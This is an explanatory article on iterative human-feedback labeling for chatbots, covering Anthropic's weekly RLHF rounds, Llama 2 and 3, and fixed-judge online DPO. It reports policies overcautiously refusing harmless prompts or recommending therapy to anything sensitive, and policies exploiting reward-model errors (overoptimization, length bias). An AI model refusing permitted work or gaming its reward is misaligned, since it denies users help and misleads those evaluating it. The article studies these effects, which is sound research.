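OpenAI never measured how much InstructGPT would have gained from more labels on its newest policies. In April 2022 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment that came close to measuring this for a chatbot. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Roughly once a week, for about five weeks, they replaced the models their labelers were talking to. They also compared two policies trained on equal numbers of labels. One policy used only labels comparing the first model's replies.

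### The weekly loop

Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork chatted with the models. At each turn they picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply.

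In each round, Anthropic added the new comparisons to all the earlier ones, trained new reward models and policies from scratch, and put the new policies into the chat interface. It planned to repeat this "indefinitely". Bai and colleagues called the process online training, but the labeling was done in batches, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also treats it as learning in batches. Wolf and colleagues credit Anthropic with using the approach first, although OpenAI had already alternated between labeling and retraining in its 2020 summarization work. In Wolf and colleagues' later simulations, pooling the labels and starting each policy afresh, as Anthropic had done, worked best.

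The comparisons came in three sets:

| Set | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n | The initial model, with an early reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained with reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | None |

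The initial model had learned to behave as if every conversation began with examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Its replies, with or without best-of-n selection, account for 86% of the comparisons.

Quality control was light. Anthropic's researchers checked the workers' writing but not their choices, and agreed with those choices on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers had agreed with their labelers 77% of the time. Anthropic was counting on plentiful, varied data to make up for the noise in the labels.

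Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, which would give workers less varied pairs to compare. To limit this, the team often deployed several policies at once, from different rounds and different points in training. The KL penalty did little to keep the policies close to the labeled replies. Its strength β was 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered a policy's reward by less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

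The weekly rounds added no labels for harmlessness, the objective on which the team had seen a clear case of overoptimization. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores were at the top of the range covered by the labeled data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it.

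More harmlessness labels of the same kind would probably not have helped much. Workers had always continued the conversation from the more harmful reply, so after the first turn the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. The team partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have workers pick the best reply in future. (Later in 2022 Anthropic used a language model to make harmlessness comparisons, in a method called Constitutional AI.)

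### Two reward models from one set of labels

Asking people to compare policies from different points in training is the most direct way to find out when a reward model becomes unreliable, but it is slow and expensive. Bai and colleagues also devised a test that needed no new labels. They split the base and best-of-n comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against the first reward model and scored its replies with the second. If the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first model, the second should give it lower scores than the first.

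The two models agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, which were replies it wrote during reinforcement learning, not human labels. After that, the first model's scores rose above the second's.

The team repeated the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series it trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other it used a reward model of the same size as the policy. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small ones eventually did poorly when the 52-billion-parameter model scored them.

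The figure of 150,000 is not a general limit, because the test capped replies at 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words, and different training settings would probably have moved the point of divergence.

The test can also miss errors. Both halves contained the same kinds of replies, so both reward models could overrate a kind of reply that neither was trained on. In the invented example of news summaries, training one reward model on each half of the 20-to-40-word comparisons would produce two models that both favor 120-word summaries. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' failures may be correlated.

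Both reward models in Anthropic's test were built on language models with the same pretraining data, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point to in *Helping or Herding* as another reason for correlated failures. They trained five language models that differed only in random seed and made five reward models from each. One of their tasks used Anthropic's 44,000 base helpfulness comparisons. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. But when one of them picked the best of several replies, reward models from other pretraining runs scored its picks significantly lower than those from the same run did. So the second model in Anthropic's test may have shared some of the first's mistakes, and the policy may have started exploiting errors before 150,000 samples.

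Combining reward models from different pretraining runs helped, but it did not remove errors that all the models shared. Assistants trained against the combined scores still overused formulaic answer formats.

### The last policy is always ahead of its labels

Anthropic also ran a more expensive test on the final online policies, in which workers compared versions from different points in training. The results are given on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. A one-point difference in reward-model score corresponds to 174 Elo points, or a 73% chance that the higher-scoring version wins a comparison.

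The policies improved significantly during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted. A good part of the gap arose because the reward model scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written, whereas the workers had whole conversations with the policies they were judging. Score differences may also not be additive. If A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 above C, the formula gives A an 88% chance of beating B, B the same chance of beating C, and A a 98% chance of beating C, but A might beat C less often than that. The third cause Bai and colleagues list is that the policy had found replies the reward model overrated.

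Retraining did not remove overoptimization, even though the final reward model was trained on all the data. In batched labeling, each new policy trains against a reward model that was trained on replies from earlier policies but not from the new one. Lambert calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is a learned model.

A comparison with professional writers gave similar results, with workers preferring the online assistant's replies 56% of the time. The reward model also typically scored the assistant's replies higher, but Bai and colleagues thought this might largely reflect overfitting. They also warned that many of the writers' questions were easy.

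### Reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence

For much of training, the gain in the reward model's score followed a simple rule:

gain ≈ c · √KL(π ‖ π₀),

where c is a constant for a given run. Bai and colleagues explain it by considering a small change to the policy, of size δ. The starting policy has not been optimized for the reward, so a small change in the right direction raises the score in proportion to δ. The KL divergence starts at zero and cannot become negative, so it begins at its minimum and grows in proportion to δ². The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

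Suppose a policy can give only two replies, a good one worth 1 point and a bad one worth 0, and initially picks each half the time. Raising the good reply's probability to 60% increases the average score by 0.1 points, with a KL divergence of 0.020 nats from the initial policy. Raising it to 70% doubles the gain to 0.2 points but roughly quadruples the divergence to 0.082 nats.

The explanation holds only for small changes, and Bai and colleagues took the fit as a sign that most of training stays within that range. They suggested that a policy in this range may be concentrating on things the original model could already do, not learning new skills. They also guessed that the rule might be an upper limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a version of this:

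gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π ‖ π₀)).

Here σ measures how much the scores of the starting model's outputs vary. The proof requires very high and very low scores to be about as rare as in a bell curve, or rarer. If σ is 1, a divergence of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2 points, and 8 nats allows at most 4. Under these conditions, the limit applies to every training algorithm.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact gain of the best possible policy without assuming anything about the distribution of scores. With a KL penalty of strength β, it is

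β · [KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π)].

When the scores follow a bell curve, this equals Mroueh's limit. In the experiments, best-of-n sampling came close to the best possible gain, while PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm Anthropic had used, fell well short.

The rule matters for labeling because raising the score moves the policy disproportionately far from the replies people first compared. The gain is only in the reward model's score, which in Anthropic's split-data test kept rising after it had diverged from the second reward model's score.

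### Why Anthropic wanted labels on its best replies

For ordinary replies, the scores from a reward model trained on helpfulness data predicted workers' choices well. When the model gave one reply a 73% chance of winning, workers chose it about 73% of the time. But when both replies in a pair scored highly, the model predicted workers' choices less accurately, and its accuracy fell further as the scores rose.

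Bai and colleagues give three reasons. Good replies may be harder to tell apart, two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores, and the training data contained few excellent replies. New labels can directly address only the shortage of excellent replies, which was their main argument for iterating. A policy trained to earn high scores produces the kind of replies the data lacks, and comparisons of those replies can then be used to train the next reward model.

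The data changed as intended. The final reward model scored the best-of-n replies higher than the base replies, and the online replies higher still. Its scores matched workers' choices on 74% of held-out comparisons in the base set, 70% in the best-of-n set and 67% in the online set. The same model produced all three figures, so the decline does not mean that the reward model was getting worse. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better replies being harder to tell apart, but the online set was also the smallest, so the model was trained on fewer comparisons of that kind.

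Collecting more comparisons of the older kinds would have improved the reward models slowly. Anthropic fitted a formula to the models' accuracy on the base and best-of-n helpfulness data. If the formula uses natural logarithms, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point. OpenAI had found nearly the same gain for summaries.

### The same number of labels, with and without newer replies

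Workers clearly preferred the online assistants to ones trained only on the base and best-of-n data. But the online assistants were trained using about 20% more comparisons and better settings, including a reward model that could process longer conversations. So Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies, trained with the same settings and only for helpfulness.

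| | Policy trained on older replies | Policy trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Base comparisons | about 44,000 | about 15,000 |
| Best-of-n comparisons | None | about 15,000 |
| Online comparisons | None | about 15,000 |

Each policy had its own reward model. Workers compared versions of the two policies from several points in training and "clearly preferred" the policy trained on the mixture. Bai and colleagues report the result as curves of Elo scores, not a single win rate.

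The developer in this experiment did better by replacing two-thirds of the old comparisons than by keeping them all. The totals were equal, so more labels cannot explain the result. This supports relabeling more strongly than InstructGPT or OpenAI's 2020 summarization project does, since neither included such a comparison.

But the experiment doesn't show that weekly retraining was necessary. Only a third of the mixture came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Another third came from best-of-n sampling, and a developer could collect that data in a single extra round after training one reward model. Training one more policy on only the base and best-of-n comparisons would have shown how much the online data added.

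The prompts and the workers changed along with the replies. Each policy was trained partly on prompts from its own set of comparisons, so the second policy also learned from newer conversations. Bai and colleagues think the workers' quality probably improved during the project, which would have made the later labels better whatever the models wrote, although experienced workers may also have drifted toward more esoteric conversations. Asking the same workers to label some of the initial model's replies in the final weeks would have helped separate these effects. With one run of each kind, part of the difference could also be luck, as in OpenAI's 2019 comparison of labeling schedules.

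### How many rounds are worth running

Bai and colleagues don't report how much each week's retraining added, so a developer can't use their results to decide when to stop. In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, most of the gains came by the third round. Anthropic's team expected reinforcement learning to bring diminishing returns once scores were high. Comparisons probably also become harder to judge as replies improve.

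Weekly retraining is at least easier to sustain than the continuous labeling OpenAI tried in 2019. Anthropic's workers could label while the researchers trained and tested other models, and the team did much of its analysis on the older data while the online comparisons were still coming in.

Some errors would have remained after any number of rounds of retraining. Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues warn that human feedback stops penalizing errors once they become subtle enough.

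## Llama 2 and Llama 3: new human comparisons before each round of training

Meta used weekly labeling on a much larger scale than Anthropic had. People made about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, whereas Anthropic's project had used about 162,000. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains that Meta collected new comparisons before each round of training because a reward model soon becomes inaccurate on a newer policy's outputs.

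### How a choice between two replies became a reward

Meta first trained its models to imitate example answers, and stopped collecting these at 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so the team had the annotators spend their time comparing answers instead.

An annotator wrote a prompt, read replies from two variants of the model and picked the better reply. The annotator then graded the difference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Annotators had separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they tried to provoke a bad reply and then picked the safer of the two, whereas Anthropic's workers had picked the more harmful one.

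Meta used the two kinds of label to train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because a reply can be helpful but unsafe, such as detailed instructions for making a bomb. Both started from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the model they were scoring. A mismatch could have led them to favor invented facts.

Meta put the grades into the usual loss as a margin m:

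loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m).

In one version, the margin m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest grade. When the chosen reply scores 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. With that margin, the chosen reply needs a lead of 2 points to bring the loss back to 0.31, which pushes the scores of clearly different replies further apart. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.4% on pairs with the top grade and from 62.5% to 63.0% overall.

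Meta trained five versions of the policy, V1 to V5. Through V4, it used only a form of best-of-n sampling, in which the latest model generated several answers to each prompt and Meta fine-tuned the model on the answer that the best available reward model scored highest. For V5, Meta added reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm Anthropic had used. Each new version started again from the base model, as in the variant that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' simulations.

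The PPO runs were short, with 200 to 400 steps of 512 replies each, or about 102,000 to 205,000 replies per run. People made 249,000 comparisons in the last weekly batch alone, so human labeling was no longer tiny compared with the reinforcement learning it supported. The reward models still did most of the evaluation, because they also scored the many answers that the sampling stage needed.

### What the third version forgot

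V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing poems that rhyme, though the model was otherwise still improving. The researchers noticed this by reading its output. Up to that point, each version had trained only on the best answers sampled from the version before it, so a skill that was rare in V2's selected answers could fade in V3.

For later versions, Touvron and colleagues added the best answers from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2. They report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

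This repair required no new human labels. The old comparisons were still in the reward models' training data, and only the policy's old answers had been dropped from its own training. A developer who collects new outputs every round therefore has a reason to keep the old ones too.

### Fourteen weekly batches

| Weekly batch | Comparisons | Average reply length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 |
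| 4 | 36,206 | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 |

The total was 1,418,091 comparisons. The last three batches supplied about 45% of them, and the first seven only 20%. Meta hired more annotators over time, and they worked faster as they became familiar with the task.

This growth shifted the pooled data toward recent models without the need to discard old labels. Suppose the current policy writes a kind of reply that appears only in the latest batch. With 14 equal batches, that batch would make up 7% of the labels, and the coverage coefficient in Tang and colleagues' error bound would be 3.7. Meta's last batch made up 18%, which lowers the coefficient to 2.4.

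There were fourteen batches of comparisons but only five model versions, so several weeks of comparisons probably came from the same generation of models. Labeling was therefore less closely matched to updates of the policy than "weekly" suggests.

Meta did not publish what the labels cost. *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post by Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects, estimates that the comparisons cost about $8 million, or about $5.60 each. The post corrects an earlier figure of $20 million, which came from confusing prompts with turns of conversation. The $8 million would be between 18% and 40% of his estimate for the whole project. The Atari comparisons of 2017 had cost less than a cent each, but each took only a few seconds. In the last Llama 2 batch, a reply and the conversation before it together averaged about 1,000 tokens.

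### Better models made the choices harder

As Llama 2-Chat improved, the two replies in a pair became harder to tell apart. The share of pairs in the lowest grade grew dramatically over the 14 batches, while the share graded "significantly better" fell. The reward models did poorly on close pairs. These are the accuracies of each model on test comparisons of its own kind:

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
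|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Meta paid for one judgment per comparison, which carries little information when people are almost evenly divided between the two replies. If people split 80 to 20, a majority vote of seven people picks the preferred reply about 97% of the time. If they split 55 to 45, it takes around 270 people to reach 95%.

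Mistakes also do less harm when the two replies are nearly equally good. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different replies matters most for improving the policy. On those pairs, the reward models were much more accurate than they were on average, especially on safety.

Harder prompts can widen the gap between responses again. By design, annotators wrote fairly simple prompts for the first models and more complex ones later. Meta measured the change by having models answer the prompts from each batch and scoring the answers with a reward model. The scores fell steadily from early batches to late ones, so the prompts had apparently become harder. This partly explains how labeling could remain worthwhile even as near-ties became more common.

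### Did old reward models really become inaccurate?

According to Touvron and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it isn't exposed to the kind of replies the latest model produces. They therefore collected human comparisons of the latest model's replies before training the next one. They support the claim by citing an earlier paper on a different system rather than by measuring the effect on Llama 2.

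Their results fit the claim but also fit other explanations. Replies in the last batch were 63% longer than in the first, so the outputs had shifted, though harder prompts may call for longer answers from any model. The reward models improved as each week's comparisons arrived and were still improving at the end. But each new batch made the data both larger and more recent, so a developer can't tell from these results whether another 200,000 comparisons of V1's replies would have helped as much as 200,000 of V4's. Larger reward models also did better than smaller ones trained on the same data.

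Even a measured fall in accuracy would have been ambiguous, because near-ties became more common. Based on the accuracies in the table above, the helpfulness model would score 66.0% on a batch with equal numbers of all four grades. It would score 61.7% on a batch with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the clearest grade to the closest, a drop of about 4 points with no change in the model.

Touvron and colleagues do not report comparing a frozen reward model trained on the first few batches with one trained on the same number of newer labels, using later batches as the test. This would have been a simple experiment, because Meta had set aside 1,000 test comparisons from every batch. They also report no policy trained against a frozen early reward model.

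Meta published much of that test three years later, for another product. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a chatbot for social conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built on Llama 3.1. Four reward models each learned from all the comparisons available at the time, and the developers tested every one of them on every batch. On pairs of replies to finished conversations, the results were as follows:

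| Reward model trained on labels through | September 2024 pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy was 15 points lower on pairs collected less than a month later. A reward model retrained with October's labels scored 72.1% on the same October pairs, so closely matched pairs can't explain the drop. The results were worse when annotators chatted with the model live. The September reward model was right on 60.8% of September's live comparisons and on 50.0% to 51.3% of later ones, about the same as guessing.

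The table also helps separate the effect of the labels' age from the effect of their number. Three further batches raised accuracy on September's pairs by less than 2 points, while adding December's labels raised accuracy on December's pairs by 12 points. More labels helped much more on kinds of data the reward model did not already cover, which agrees with the theoretical result of Ackermann and colleagues.

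This is the clearest measurement so far of a commercial reward model becoming unreliable within weeks. Changes in the policy may not have been the only cause, because users' conversations also changed and the product gained new features such as image generation. The developers kept their labeling guidelines nearly constant, so a change in the instructions is an unlikely explanation. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train the same starting model on two sets of prompts, one from conversations with the latest model and one from conversations with earlier versions. Users who talked to the model trained on the recent prompts engaged 10.6% more by the paper's measure of depth. Some of the benefit of repeated collection may therefore come from fresh prompts, which need no human comparisons.

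A frozen reward model that loses accuracy on new pairs also won't necessarily ruin a policy. If it is right 57% of the time, it might still improve the policy slowly, or it might reward something absurd. The only way to find out is to train a policy against it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) repeats Meta's argument that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly, but proposes a less expensive remedy than new human comparisons. Its method retrains the reward model on samples from the current policy. One part helps the reward model represent the new kinds of text, and another adds simulated preferences. This may make better use of the old human labels, but it adds no human judgments of the new samples.

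### Looking for a misleading score

Meta picked the best candidates in each round mainly by their reward-model scores, to save money and time, and had people evaluate the major versions later. It checked in several ways whether the scores could be trusted.

Three annotators rated each answer in a set on a scale of 1 to 7, and the average reward-model score rose with their ratings. This comparison did not test the reward models under heavier optimization.

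The team also scored its models with a second, more general reward model, trained on public comparison data. It saw no divergence between the two sets of scores and suggested that repeated updates may have prevented it. The second model was not fully independent, because Meta had also mixed public comparisons into the training data for its own reward models. It may also have been inaccurate. Two existing public reward models agreed with Meta's annotators on only 53% and 54% of helpfulness comparisons, though they reached 67% and 68% on Anthropic's. Both were much smaller than Meta's reward models, and Meta's comparisons were hard enough that GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on only 59% of them.

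Comparisons with ChatGPT give more reason for caution:

- Meta's own reward models preferred Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3.
- GPT-4 gave it a smaller lead, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time.
- People preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of cases and called 31.5% ties. Leaving out the ties, it won about 53%.

The prompt sets differed, so these results are not strictly comparable. But the lead shrank as the judge became less closely related to the training reward, as one would expect if training had raised the policy's reward-model scores somewhat more than it improved the answers in people's judgment. The human result also depended on the system prompt. When ChatGPT answered without the one Meta had written for both models, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose from 36% to 44%.

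Reward-model scores missed at least one side effect of safety training. In one experiment, the team increased the safety data from none to about 100,000 examples while keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples. Average safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores stayed level, but people using the models noticed that they had become overcautious. The team then built a set of 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", and found that wrongful refusals increased with the amount of safety data. On ordinary helpfulness prompts, such refusals remained rare, at about 0.05%, so they would have barely changed an average score.

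One of Meta's less expensive checks for regressions used labels it needed anyway. When a new version of the model was ready, annotators compared its replies with the previous version's in the next batch of labeling. Their choices showed whether the new version had gotten worse, and Meta then used them as training data. A developer who stops collecting comparisons also loses this check.

More than 350 people also tried to make the models misbehave, in repeated exercises over several months. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The team used what these people found to train later models.

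### Llama 3 kept old labels for one job and dropped them for another

Meta repeated the cycle six times for its next family of models, the largest of which had 405 billion parameters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In every round, people compared replies from the latest models, and Meta trained a new reward model. Meta used it to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, then fine-tuned the base model on the picks together with other data. By the usual best-of-n formula, the KL divergence between the picks and the output of the model that generated them is only 1.4 to 2.4 nats, so Meta relied on the reward model for a fairly modest change in each round.

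The final stage of each round used direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of a reward model. Meta also tried PPO, but DPO needed less compute and gave better results, especially in following instructions.

The reward model trained on preference data from every round so far, whereas DPO used only the latest batches. Meta's reason was that recent comparisons, made with the best models of the previous round, better match the policy being trained. The difference makes sense because even a pair of clumsy early replies can help a reward model separate good from bad over a wide range of quality. DPO changes the policy's probabilities for the two replies directly. If the current policy would write neither, making one more likely relative to the other does little to show which of its present replies should become more likely.

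Annotators still graded each preference on four levels, but Meta now used only pairs with the top two grades to train the reward model and for DPO. If near-ties became more common each round, as they had with Llama 2, each usable label would have become more expensive. Meta also dropped the margin from the loss after finding that it helped less as the data grew.

Editing could also supply a clear difference when a model's two replies were about equally good. After choosing one, annotators could improve it themselves or prompt the model to revise it. The edited reply then ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

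Discarding close pairs may not always be necessary. In *CharacterFlywheel*, three annotators judged the same pairs. A reward model trained only on the unanimous pairs was no more accurate on unanimous test pairs (70.9%) than one trained on a single randomly chosen label for every pair, including the disputed ones (71.0%). The choice of test set mattered more. Training appeared to raise accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when tested on randomly chosen single labels, but from 66.8% to 71.0% when tested on unanimous pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* warns that factual tasks may need stricter agreement than judgments about which reply is more engaging.

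Meta also collected new comparisons for Llama 3 to cover new abilities. About 82% of the comparisons concerned general English, 7% coding, 5% other languages, and 6% reasoning and the use of tools such as search engines. Meta trained specialist models for code and for other languages partly to give annotators better replies to judge. For tool use, annotators started with single exchanges, then moved to longer dialogues, and then to tasks with several steps. Meta would have needed labels for the new abilities even if the old reward model had stayed perfectly accurate on old tasks.

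Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not compare six rounds with two or three, so it does not show that six were necessary. Meta also fixed some faults without more labeling. When early training data contained too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, Meta used handwritten rules to remove or rebalance the examples.

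## Online training in 2024 and 2025 with a fixed judge in place of people

Meta paid people to compare its newest models' replies before every round of Llama 3 training. Most open-source developers can't afford that, and in 2024 several groups trained in rounds without collecting new human comparisons. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed recipe. In each round, the current policy writes new answers, and a reward model trained beforehand picks the better ones. The paper calls this online training, but it is one-time labeling because the human labels are all collected before the first round.

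Batched labeling provides both fresh samples and fresh human judgments. These experiments keep the fresh samples but use a fixed judge in place of people, so they help show how much of the benefit of relabeling comes from each.

### The procedure and its guarantee

The recipe follows a formal description that Xiong and colleagues gave in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. It assumes a preference oracle, a source that can compare any two answers to a prompt and picks the first with some fixed probability. Each round has four steps:

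1. Train the policy on all the comparisons collected so far.
2. Draw m prompts, and have two versions of the policy each answer every prompt.
3. Ask the oracle which answer in each pair is better.
4. Add the m comparisons to the pool.

One version of the policy is the best guess so far, and the other is deliberately different because comparing two nearly identical answers gives little information. If an answer's true score is a weighted sum of d features, roughly d rounds of d/ε² comparisons each are enough to find a policy within ε of the best one. With 10 features and ε = 0.1, that would be about 10 rounds of 1,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

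*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* drops the assumption that answers have scores. People as a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no answer is best. The goal is instead a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, apart from the effect of the KL penalty. For labels collected once, the paper bounds the policy's shortfall by a multiple of √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is a coverage coefficient similar to the one in Tang and colleagues' bound. If C is 100 times larger, a developer needs 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee. The paper reports an average KL divergence of 456 nats between two Gemma chat models of different sizes, and concludes that C is probably extremely large in realistic cases.

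The guarantee for the rounds assumes that the oracle's preferences are the ones the developer cares about. When a reward model is the oracle, the same proof guarantees progress toward whatever the reward model scores highest, even where its scores are wrong.

### Three rounds with a judge built from public data

Dong and colleagues trained their judge on about 849,000 comparisons from ten public datasets. People supplied 32% of these comparisons, GPT-4 62%, and GPT-3.5 the rest. The datasets contained no answers from the policy that the team was about to train, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that had so far been trained only to imitate example answers.

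Training ran for three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. The policy wrote 16 answers per prompt (another passage in the paper gives 8), the judge scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a pair. DPO then trained the policy on all the pairs collected so far. In total, the judge scored up to 960,000 answers and produced up to 60,000 comparisons. At $5.60 per comparison, Lambert's estimate for Llama 2, 60,000 human comparisons would have cost about $340,000.

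Each round of training continued from the latest policy. Wolf and colleagues' simulated policies never recovered when trained this way, but Dong and colleagues saw no loss compared with restarting, and this approach halved the training time.

| Model (8 billion parameters) | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10.2% | 7.69 | 5.6% |
| One pass of DPO on existing comparisons | 22.5% | 8.17 | 22.4% |
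| Three rounds with the fixed judge | 31.3% | 8.46 | 29.1% |
| Meta's own Llama 3 chat model | 22.9% | 8.16 | 20.6% |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a model's answers beat those of a version of GPT-4, and the results here are corrected for length. MT-Bench is a score out of 10, and Arena-Hard is a win rate on 500 prompts from real users.

The table overstates how much fresh samples contributed, because the one-pass policy learned from a different dataset, with different labels as well as different samples. GPT-4 supplied most of the judge's labels and also graded AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, so the rounds may have trained the policy to match GPT-4's preferences in particular.

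Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made a cleaner comparison with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. One pass of DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. They then trained a reward model on the same dataset and had it judge new samples from the policy. The win rate rose to 13.6% after one round and 13.9% after two. They added no new preference labels, so the extra 3.8 points must have come from the new samples and the new prompts used in these rounds.

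This can be consistent with the theorem that processing old labels cannot add information, because the policy may not have extracted everything the labels contained. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a reward model usually generalizes better than a policy does. Lin and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing ordinary reward models with the scores implied by a DPO policy's own probabilities. The two were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the training dataset. On other datasets, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in 95% of the experiments, with an average lead of 3 percentage points across five kinds of distribution shift. When the DPO policy's implied scores served as the judge instead, two rounds reached only 11.1%. Training on fresh samples seems to transfer to the policy what the reward model had already learned.

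Dong and colleagues cite a dozen papers in which online versions of DPO and similar methods clearly beat the offline ones. They recommend one, Guo and colleagues' *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024), for its extensive experiments with several training methods. In those experiments, a language model compares the new samples during training.

### The judge's taste for length

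The scores of Dong and colleagues' judge had an average correlation of only 0.06 with the length of an answer. Even so, the trained policy wrote much longer answers than the imitation model. The team tried subtracting a penalty from each score:

adjusted score = score − 0.001 × (number of characters).

An answer 500 characters longer than another must then score half a point higher to rank above it. The policy's answers became 42% shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. On Arena-Hard, which had no correction for length, its win rate fell from 29.1% to 22.1%.

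Scores from another public reward model, UltraRM-13B, had a correlation of 0.19 with answer length. With it as the judge, the answers became longer still, and the policy had a win rate of only 20.7% on AlpacaEval 2, lower than the policy trained with a single pass of DPO. By this measure, fresh samples apparently helped little when the judge was poor. UltraRM-13B was also weak at evaluating reasoning, and the team suggests that it may have rewarded code for having many comments.

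People still helped choose the final model. Some settings produced AlpacaEval scores as high as 44.8% but significantly worse results on academic tests, so the team had people evaluate answers to randomly chosen prompts before deciding which model to present.

### A true judge and a learned copy of it

Sun, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia varied the samples and the judge separately in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025). Their simulated labeler was Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a 340-billion-parameter reward model. They trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 120,000 prompts. The table shows how often each trained policy beat its starting model on new prompts, according to the simulated labeler.

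| Answers used in training | Source of the judgments | 8B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model's | Simulated labeler, comparisons only (DPO) | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Starting model's | Simulated labeler, exact scores | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Current policy's | Simulated labeler, exact scores | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Current policy's | Reward model trained on the old comparisons | 57.3% | 52.9% |

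The last three rows use the same training objective. Fresh samples added 8 to 9 points when the simulated labeler scored them, a setup that corresponds to people labeling every new answer. When a reward model trained on the old comparisons scored them instead, the 70-billion-parameter policy barely improved on its starting model. During training, the learned reward model's score kept rising while the true reward fell. A developer with only the old comparisons would have gotten much better results by running DPO on them without sampling new answers.

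Sun and colleagues say that they trained the learned reward model naively and left better methods to future work. They also ran each 70-billion-parameter setting only once. Lin and colleagues' learned judge had helped, although GPT-4 both labeled UltraFeedback, its training data, and graded AlpacaEval, the test. One likely reason for the different results is that UltraFeedback has answers from four models for each prompt, whereas Nvidia's comparisons all came from one starting model. Nvidia's policy also trained against its judge continuously, which may have given it more opportunity to exploit the judge's errors than two rounds of DPO did.

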